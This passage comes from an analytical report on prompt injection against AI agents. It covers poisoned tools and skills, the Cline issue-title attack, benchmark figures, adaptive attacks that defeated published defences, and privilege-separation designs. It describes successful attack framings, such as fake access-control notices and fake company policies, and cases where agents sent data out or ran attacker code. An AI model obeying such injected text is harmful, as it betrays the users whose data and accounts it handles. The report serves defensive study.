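The risk depends on how the component receives updates. Noma points out that an MCP server set to use the "latest" version fetches any new version each time the agent loads it. Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, so they are less exposed to malicious updates. Fixing a package's version number stops it from updating automatically, but the security company AIR claims to have found a way around a safeguard of this kind. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker swap an approved plugin for a malicious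 one, even when the agent was supposed to check the plugin's digital fingerprint.

Users of a hosted tool can't stay on an old version. The operator can change the program at any time and can give different answers to different customers. A scanner can still record each tool's description and raise an alarm when it changes. Alfred and Bob built one that caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. They say its main weaknesses are that it could miss an attack in plain language and that it treats whatever it first sees as safe.

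A hostile operator can also put the instructions in the tool's replies instead of its description. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with identical malicious text placed in an old debugging file, a log, or an error message returned by a service the agent used. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of trials using the file, 35.6% using the log and 93.3% using the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

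Programmers routinely act on error messages, which may explain why the agents followed them. The researchers built the service and the tasks themselves. The clerk's assistant also has less reason to follow technical advice from a freight tracker. The attack succeeded less often on two commercial coding agents than on the research set-up, but it still worked in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products blocked many blunt commands, though some of these often worked once the researchers reworded them as general diagnostic advice.

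An attacker who controls a live service can also repeat the instruction, or change the service's next reply based on what the agent has just done. A poisoned description can't adapt until the agent loads it again.

### From an issue title to a malicious release

In early 2026, an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, combined hostile instructions with a malicious package. Cline used an AI bot to sort the issues people filed on its GitHub page, which are usually bug reports and requests. The wiki page *The Lethal Trifecta*, from AI Agent Knowledge Base, briefly describes the attack.

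1. The attacker filed an issue with a prompt injection in its title.
2. The bot read the title as part of its normal work and followed the instruction. It could run commands, and it worked in a build system that held secrets.
3. From there, the attacker reached the credentials for publishing Cline's package on npm.
4. A malicious release of the package followed.

The bot had all three elements of the lethal trifecta: it read text that anyone could write, it had access to secrets, and it could run commands that sent data out. The people who installed the release received it as an update from Cline. They had no contact with the bot and had probably never seen the issue, so safeguards against prompt injection in their own agents would not have helped them.

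FeedBagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* links to a story whose headline gives a figure of about 4,000 affected developer machines. The story appears to be about the Cline attack, but the headline doesn't mention Cline, so the figure is uncertain.

A maintainer who reads every GitHub issue can still miss an instruction hidden in one. Microsoft demonstrated this by putting one in an HTML comment, which web pages don't display. The issue looked normal on GitHub, but an AI agent that read its raw text also received the comment. Microsoft found the same general weakness in products from several vendors.

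An attacker can use one project's credentials to reach others. The stealer in agent-framework also looked for npm and PyPI credentials, which the attacker could use to publish malicious versions of the victims' own packages.

### How common are poisoned components?

The largest recent survey comes from Ox Security, one of the companies that detected the agent-framework attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the survey covered 542,207 open-source components (npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills) between July and October 2026. Ox sells software security, so it benefits if customers see agent tools as a new danger.

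Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and code that runs on installation or import in 16%. Among the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none contained such code. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged, so readers can't work out from these percentages how likely a randomly chosen server or skill is to be malicious. But the percentages do suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of the problem, especially among skills.

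Ox also found that 44% of skills, apparently again counting only flagged ones, told the agent to send data out. This is more than the 26% with prompt injection or tool poisoning, so some of these instructions must belong to another category. A legitimate skill for sending invoices would also tell the agent to send data out, so the instruction alone is weak evidence of an attack.

Another figure, that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, is harder to interpret because it could refer to all the servers Ox surveyed or only to those it flagged as suspicious. If it refers to all of them, outsiders can't verify the code behind most of the servers. The second reading is more likely, because the article's next figure is that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed, which can't plausibly apply to all MCP servers. In that case, the 67% figure is little evidence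 about servers that weren't flagged.

If the 82% figure means that most suspicious servers were hostile from the start, a rug-pull alarm that detects changes would miss them, and postmark-mcp would be an exception. However, Ox may have first observed a server long after its release. For example, a server that turned hostile in June would appear malicious from the start in a survey that began in July.

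Noma found that about one in four MCP servers exposes an agent to code execution. This measures what the servers can do, not whether they are malicious, and a legitimate server may need to run code. Such a server becomes dangerous if an attacker takes control of it or tricks the agent that uses it.

In February 2026, the security company Snyk reported that it had scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76, or about 1.9%, were malicious, according to Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*. Obot, a vendor, also writes of 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number probably counts skills with any security flaw, since it is 36.8% of the skills scanned and Obot says 36% had flaws. Days after Snyk's report, the Chinese security team Antiy CERT reported a campaign that had poisoned 1,184 skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. A single campaign can change the share of malicious skills on a marketplace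 within weeks, so Snyk's 1.9% is a poor guide to what the clerk's developer would find there now.

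## Can training, filters or user approval stop hostile instructions?

Even if every package and vendor behind the clerk's assistant were sound, it would still have to read her suppliers' emails, which may contain hostile instructions. Developers try to stop the assistant from following them by training the model, marking text from outside, screening that text with a second model, or asking the user before the assistant acts. These measures stop most attacks in current tests, and the newest models resist attacks much better than earlier ones. But when researchers studied published training and filtering methods first, they broke most of the ones they attacked.

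### How the defences work

Training can teach a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks highest, then the user's request, then text from emails, web pages and tools. The developer prepares examples in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, then adjusts the model's weights until it usually carries out the request and ignores the document's instruction. If an invoice contains the line "reply with the price comparison", such a model should read the line as part of the invoice rather than follow it. But the model has learned only a tendency to follow the ranking, and an attacker can write text that resembles a higher-ranking source.

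Some defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers so that trusted and outside text look different to the model, and explains in the prompt what the markers mean. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction in the context is the user's.

A filter is a separate model, usually a much smaller one, that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the agent uses it. Microsoft's XPIA protection, which the ReLeak emails got past, is one example. Some filters check the agent's output instead.

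Filters can also block harmless text, and because attacks are rare, most of what they block may be harmless. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one web page in 100,000. At that rate, a filter that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

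Two research defences use a hidden test instead. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with only a request to summarise what the tools returned. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, so if both runs try to send the same email, the instruction probably came from the tool results.

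### AgentDojo

Many of these defences have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how a test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The hostile text appears where it would naturally arrive, such as in the body of an email.

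After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge the conversation. The benchmark also checks that the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user requests it directly, so that attacks don't fail simply because the agent can't do the task.

The AgentDojo paper described its original attacks as relatively simple. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops a fixed set of attacks without learning whether it would stop new ones. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks used automated methods to improve the hostile text, while existing defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

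### Twelve defences against an attacker who knows them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Ten of the defences targeted prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model.

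The automated attacks worked in a loop:

1. Generate several candidate texts.
2. Try each one on the defended system and score the result.
3. Keep the most promising candidates.
4. Use them and their scores to produce the next batch.

In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best candidates. In the reinforcement learning attack, the scores also changed the weights of the model that wrote the candidates, so it improved with practice. A third method used the target model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change, but the researchers found it unreliable. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

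| Defence | Method | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
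| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% to succeed, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

The wording of the successful attacks explains much of the difference. One that worked against sandwiching posed as an access-control notice and listed steps the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the hostile steps appear to serve that request. A text that got past Protect AI's filter described a company policy that required deleting a file whenever someone moved a meeting. A filter can't reliably block such a note without also blocking genuine office instructions. The attack on MELON told any system that was only summarising the file to ignore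 the instructions, so the harmful tool call appeared in only one of MELON's two runs.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal emailing the clerk would lack. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and the search attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. The tests used different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The results show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of security, but they don't give the probability that a hostile invoice will work on a particular assistant.

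Narisetty and colleagues cite similar results from other studies. In tests of GPT-4o mini's instruction hierarchy, existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 without any adaptation, on a scale where 1 means complete success. Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks, missed 69% of attacks on another benchmark, and all of them once the attacker changed the separator tokens.

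### What developers report now

Some developers have since begun testing their models against adaptive attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also ran a large public competition on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

The most detailed recent figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

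| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Only about one in 180 attack attempts in the coding tests succeeded, but at least one succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

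The browser test used Anthropic's auto mode as its safeguards. One layer checks tool outputs for injections and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The 129 scenarios aren't a random sample of real attacks, because attackers can invent kinds of attack that the test doesn't contain. If they were, a result of zero vulnerable scenarios would put the true share below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

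Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with other companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and other developers have published little that could be used to check it. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Llama, and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published no injection test.

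In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has also improved, largely matching Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical interface.

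But a newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, though its safeguards closed the gap in practice. In the browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

The same model's resistance to attack can also vary by setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. A good coding score would therefore be of little use to the clerk's employer in judging an assistant that uses her browser.

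### What repetition adds

Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. For example, Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with attacks that had already worked on several models. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*).

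Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results from coding environments, but Anthropic's system card reports the coding test separately. Opus 4.5's figures on that test, with extended thinking, were 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200 attempts.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p* = 0.047, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so either the attempts weren't independent or their chance of success varied, or both.

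One likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others. For example, each attempt might have a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | Independent, same chance in every case | 63% of cases vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

This simple model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match, so other explanations could fit too. It also doesn't show that the remaining 37% of cases are safe, because a thousand attempts or a new kind of attack might succeed in some of them.

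Opus 5's coding results are clustered in the same way. About 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, and these successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one.

Repetition still favours the attacker, who gains a lot from the first few attempts and can then move to another target. Suppose a criminal sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, and each email has a 0.2% chance of working, which was Opus 5's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. On average, two emails would work. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%. Most criminals would probably succeed less often, because the benchmark contains attacks from skilled testers.

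### Asking the user

With an approval step, the program shows the user a tool call and waits for her to accept or refuse it before it takes effect. This could stop the invoice attack even if the model were completely deceived, because the clerk would see that her assistant was about to send the price comparison to a supplier.

But she has to notice it. If her assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, she'll answer about 10,000 requests in a working year, and perhaps one or none will be hostile. Almost every time she reads a request carefully, she'll find nothing wrong, so she has good reason to start clicking "Approve" without reading. Security specialists call this approval fatigue.

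Nearly all requests are legitimate and users should approve them, so a high approval rate wouldn't prove that people had stopped reading. A better test would mix hostile requests with ordinary ones and count how many people refused the hostile ones. Recorded incidents offer only weak evidence of whether people read what they approve. For example, the Vercel employee who granted Context.ai "Allow All" permissions may have read the screen and accepted the risk, or may simply have wanted to try the tool.

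Even users who read approval requests carefully can miss an attack. If the assistant asks to pay the castings supplier's new account, the clerk can't tell from the account number who owns it. An approval screen would also have shown nothing wrong with the emails that postmark-mcp secretly copied. VentureBeat reports that Willison objects to expecting ordinary users to recognise suspicious actions.

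Approval works best when it is limited to a few serious actions, the screen shows the exact recipient, file or amount, and the user can check those details independently. A clerk who is asked to approve only payments to new accounts, and phones the supplier each time, is more likely to stop a fraud than one who is asked to approve every search and draft.

Since mid-August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used auto mode instead of approval prompts by default. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a company Anthropic hired to test it ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with no successful attacks. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for it that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

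When Claude tried to summarise a page on Rehberger's website, the site made the usual method fail, and Claude's attempts to work around the problem ended with it running the attacker's code. A filter that looks for hostile instructions has little to detect in such an attack, because the site contained no request to do anything harmful. A user might not have stopped it either, since each step could have looked like a reasonable attempt to finish the job.

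### A lower rate or a guarantee

Defenders of these measures point out that real attackers face harder conditions than testers. Anthropic notes that its test attackers optimise directly against the scenarios and get many attempts, while a criminal usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each try. Most of the injections Google found on the public web were crude, and even a modest filter can stop many such attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this, as one limited part of a defence.

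Better resistance also raises the attacker's costs. In the browser test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, which multiplies the average cost of a successful attack by about 8.5. That could make a carefully researched attack on a small manufacturer unprofitable. It would matter much less to someone sending the same email to thousands of companies, since each extra email costs almost nothing.

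Critics accept that the rates have fallen but don't think this justifies trusting an agent with serious actions. Willison thinks the training makes attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. He doesn't regard the 6,000 failed emails in Irarrázaval's challenge as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Narisetty and colleagues say that a defence inside the model can reduce incidents without setting a limit on them. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

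The two sides disagree more about how much harm a single failure can do than about the evidence. If a hostile email makes the assistant report the wrong delivery date, the clerk can correct the order schedule when she finds out. But a payment to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover, so even an attack success rate of 0.2% could be too high for an assistant that can make payments by itself. Systems such as Progent and CaMeL enforce rules outside the model, so some actions remain blocked even when an injection succeeds.

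## How can privileges be divided so that a deceived agent can do little harm?

If a hostile email deceives the clerk's assistant, the damage depends on what the deceived part of the assistant can do. Programmers were dividing software to limit this kind of damage long before AI agents existed, and most designs for safer agents adapt their ideas.

### Two keys and a narrow interface

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. The best known is least privilege, which they applied to every program and every user. Another is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so deceiving one of them isn't enough to open the lock. The clerk's assistant lacks this separation, because anyone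 who can steer the model can use everything the assistant has access to.

Two more of the principles are complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A filter that searches emails for hostile instructions is in effect a list of prohibitions, because it passes whatever it fails to recognise.

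In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied these ideas to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. An OpenSSH server accepts connections from strangers, but it needs the machine's highest privileges to log users in. A bug in the code that handled a stranger's data could therefore give the stranger control of the whole machine. The researchers split the work on each connection between two processes.

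1. An unprivileged process handles all communication with the network. Until the user has logged in, it can't read the server's files.
2. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to a second process, the monitor, which holds the privileges.
3. The monitor checks whether it allows that type of request at that stage of the login. If so, it carries out the operation and returns the result. If not, it shuts down.

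The monitor keeps the server's private key and lets the unprivileged process request only signatures, so an attacker who takes control of that process still can't copy the key. Provos and colleagues found that separating privileges this way limited the harm from known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered after they built the separation, without noticeably slowing the software.

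An agent is harder to divide than OpenSSH, whose monitor receives short requests in a fixed format. A supplier's email is free text, and the part the clerk needs may be free text too. If the privileged half of an agent is a language model that reads a summary of the email, a hostile instruction can remain in the summary. Designs for agents differ mainly in what they let the unprivileged half pass to the privileged half.

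### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for an agent's permissions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

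"Changing state" includes actions such as editing a file or making a payment, so the rule covers more than the data theft described by the lethal trifecta. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the rule requires that a person approve the agent's actions or that the developer provide another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant in three ways, and each has a weakness for the clerk. An assistant without A would read mail only from trusted senders. These would include the castings supplier, so an attacker using the supplier's mailbox could still reach the assistant. An assistant without B would be useless to her because it would work in a test environment with no real data. An assistant without C could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. The castings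 supplier would be a trusted recipient, so the assistant could still send it the price comparison.

Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". Willison objected that the pair can do harm without B. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user, such as those in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

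Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule much stricter than it first appears. The order schedule matters to the clerk's company, so an assistant that reads suppliers' mail and edits the schedule has all three properties even if it never sends anything. On this reading, most useful office agents need supervision, and human supervision brings back approval fatigue. Willison still thought the rule was the best practical advice available.

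Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also doesn't cover what Meta calls lower-consequence results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. These could still be serious for the clerk, because if an assistant that can't make payments gives her a criminal's account number, she may make the payment herself.

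An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts out able to browse the web and communicate externally, but without access to private data. It then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Hostile text from a web page may still be in its context, but that text can no longer make the agent send data out. The loss must be permanent because restoring communication later in the same session could allow the attack to finish.

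Starting a new session works only if nothing hostile carries over. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned memories survived into sessions that began with a fresh context, so a developer who applies the rule should count saved memory as untrusted input.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes that the quarantined model could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

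Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of her latest email.

1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email. It tells the privileged model that `$VAR1` now exists, but not what it contains.
4. The privileged model outputs a request for the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
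5. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model outputs a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply to the clerk.

A hidden instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. The controller may return that model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example by checking that the quarantined model chose one category from a fixed list.

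Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single later feature that passes text from the quarantined model to the privileged one would undo the protection. The quarantined model's output can also deceive the user. For example, a summary might include an instruction for the clerk to copy a string of seemingly meaningless characters into a website, and the characters could be an encoded copy of her email.

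The variables keep hostile text from choosing the action, but the text can still supply a value that the action uses. For example, the privileged model might ask the quarantined model to find a contact address in an email, then send a document to that address. A hostile email could supply the attacker's address. Willison credits CaMeL, a later system that checks where data comes from and where it may go, with addressing a flaw in his pattern.

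### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern deliberately restricts which tasks an agent can do.

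In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside. Suppose a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both, but it can still change what the email says. The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which can also call a model that has no tools to process untrusted text.

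Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant would rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted data, so users should lose little under the plan. That is true of some requests. If a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the steps are clear from the start, even though the assistant still has to find out who the collaborators are.

This is less true of the clerk's work. If she asks the assistant to handle the morning's supplier mail, an invoice, a delay notice and a request for a drawing each need a different action. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent. A program could contain a branch for each kind of message, but a person or the model would have to think of the kinds beforehand.

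A fixed plan can also include steps that an attacker can misuse. In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant that organises files commits to using only two commands, which find and move files. A hostile file could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. In another example, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. Because the plan has to include a search and a reply, a hidden instruction could widen the search and put the results into the reply as invisible characters, which a person would miss even when checking the draft carefully.

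### Limiting what the reader can return

The map-reduce pattern uses a separate model for each document and restricts what each model can return. Suppose a user wants to email this month's invoices to the accounts department. Each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and a later step collects the matching files and sends them. A malicious file could be misclassified as an invoice and sent to accounts, but it couldn't affect any other file.

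The same pattern would suit the clerk's comparison of quotes. A separate model would read each quote and return only the price and delivery time, as numbers. A dishonest supplier could still misstate its own price, as it could in any quote, but it couldn't insert a remark that made a competitor look worse.

In the strictest pattern, the action-selector, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results, so text in those results can't influence it. The context-minimisation pattern guards against hostile text in the user's own message. The program turns the message into something narrower, such as a database query, then removes the message from the context before the model writes an answer. This would mainly help the clerk if she had pasted a supplier's paragraph into her request.

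| Pattern | What hostile text can still affect | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool's results | Tasks outside the fixed set, and answers that depend on the model reading results |
| Plan-then-execute | Values in the planned calls, such as the body of an email | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| Code-then-execute | Values that the program handles | Tasks that need a step the program doesn't contain |
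| Map-reduce | The result for the hostile document | Open-ended comparisons between documents |
| Dual model | The contents of the variables | Decisions that require the privileged model to read the text |
| Context-minimisation | The query or summary made from the user's message | Answers that respond to the user's exact words |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns, because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat. They support the patterns with ten example designs and reason about what an attacker could do to each. They didn't attack any working systems, and a sound design could still fail if the controller has a programming error or the output format allows more than it appears to.

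### The OpenClaw experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested an agent with divided privileges in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They work at TrendAI Lab and have Trend Micro addresses. Their attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. The researchers used the 22,899 distinct texts that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase, out of 461,640 submissions.

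They first tried all of these attacks on a single OpenClaw agent, running on gpt-5-mini, that could both read and send email. Only 649 (2.83%) worked. They kept those 649 and split the agent into a reader, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor, which saw the summary and could send email.

The researchers also tested the effect of structured output. In some set-ups, the model that read the email had to write its summary in JSON, a format with named fields. The fields were the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

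| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor with structured output | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 323, and adding structured output brought it to zero. Structured output alone was far less effective. It worked worst against attacks that tried to make the assistant send out budget figures, 28.3% of which still succeeded against the single agent. The divided agent did not leak the figures, with or without structured output.

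However, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full system. Cheng and Tsao had a program check each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but they let every summary through to measure how much injected content got in. The figure is rough because the program can miss reworded instructions and may flag a harmless address.

The reader's lack of a tool for sending mail is a hard limit, because no email can give it one. The actor is also a language model and can send mail, and the leak shows that it often received text the attacker had influenced. It didn't act on that text in these tests, but they covered only gpt-5-mini and 649 particular attacks. Willison's pattern forbids passing such text to the actor at all. Cheng and Tsao accept that their defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive the summary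 and still get the actor to follow them.

Nobody in the experiment tried to do that. The contestants had written their attacks for an assistant whose privileges were not divided and which ran on older models. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break several defences that fixed attacks had almost never broken.

Cheng and Tsao's choice of attacks probably exaggerates the gains too. Each of the 649 had succeeded once against the single agent. Models don't always respond to the same text in the same way, so some might have failed on a second attempt without any defence. The last step, from two successes to none, could easily be chance.

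The task was also easier to protect than the clerk's. The user only wanted answers about her emails, so any message the agent sent counted as a failure, and an agent that never sent anything would have scored perfectly. The clerk's assistant has to send mail every day, often because a supplier's email calls for it. Cheng and Tsao don't report how well the divided agent did legitimate work. The experiment is good evidence that separation stops most ready-made attacks, but the factor of 323 is unlikely to hold for an office assistant facing an attacker who has studied it.

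### Lockdown Mode

A company can also leave an agent's privileges undivided and remove the ways it can send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that does this. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. A deceived model could still write private data into a web address, but browsing to it wouldn't deliver the data to the attacker. The mode also turns off other features that could carry data out:

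- images in replies;
- Deep Research and Agent Mode, which carry out longer tasks;
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor;
- live connectors;
- file downloads.

In terms of the Rule of Two, the mode keeps A and B and removes most of C. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The limit is better placed than the browser policy that EchoLeak and ReLeak bypassed, because it also applies to browsing requests that start on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI's announcement includes no results from attacks on the mode.

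Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that memory, file uploads, shared conversations and network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, remain available. Personal accounts can still use connectors whose data OpenAI has already copied. In a managed workplace, administrators choose which apps employees can use and what each app may do, so they can reopen a route for data theft by mistake. Even an app the company trusts can create this risk if it posts to a page many people can see.

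The mode doesn't keep hostile instructions out of the context either. An instruction in an uploaded file can still make the model give a wrong answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat. Memory keeps working while the mode is on, so an instruction saved during a locked chat might take effect later in an unlocked one.

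The mode would make the clerk's work much harder. Web searches might return last month's prices or nothing. On a personal account, the assistant couldn't change the order schedule or reply to a supplier through a connector. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and that it is meant for people like executives and security teams. An executive who wants to analyse confidential documents may lose little by using it. But the clerk's job is to correspond with outsiders, so she would probably switch it off for the tasks that expose her to attack.

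### The purchasing assistant in three parts

The clerk's company could instead rebuild her assistant to follow these patterns. A planning model that receives only her typed request would write the steps. A controller, ordinary software with read-only access to the mailbox, would then carry them out using three components.

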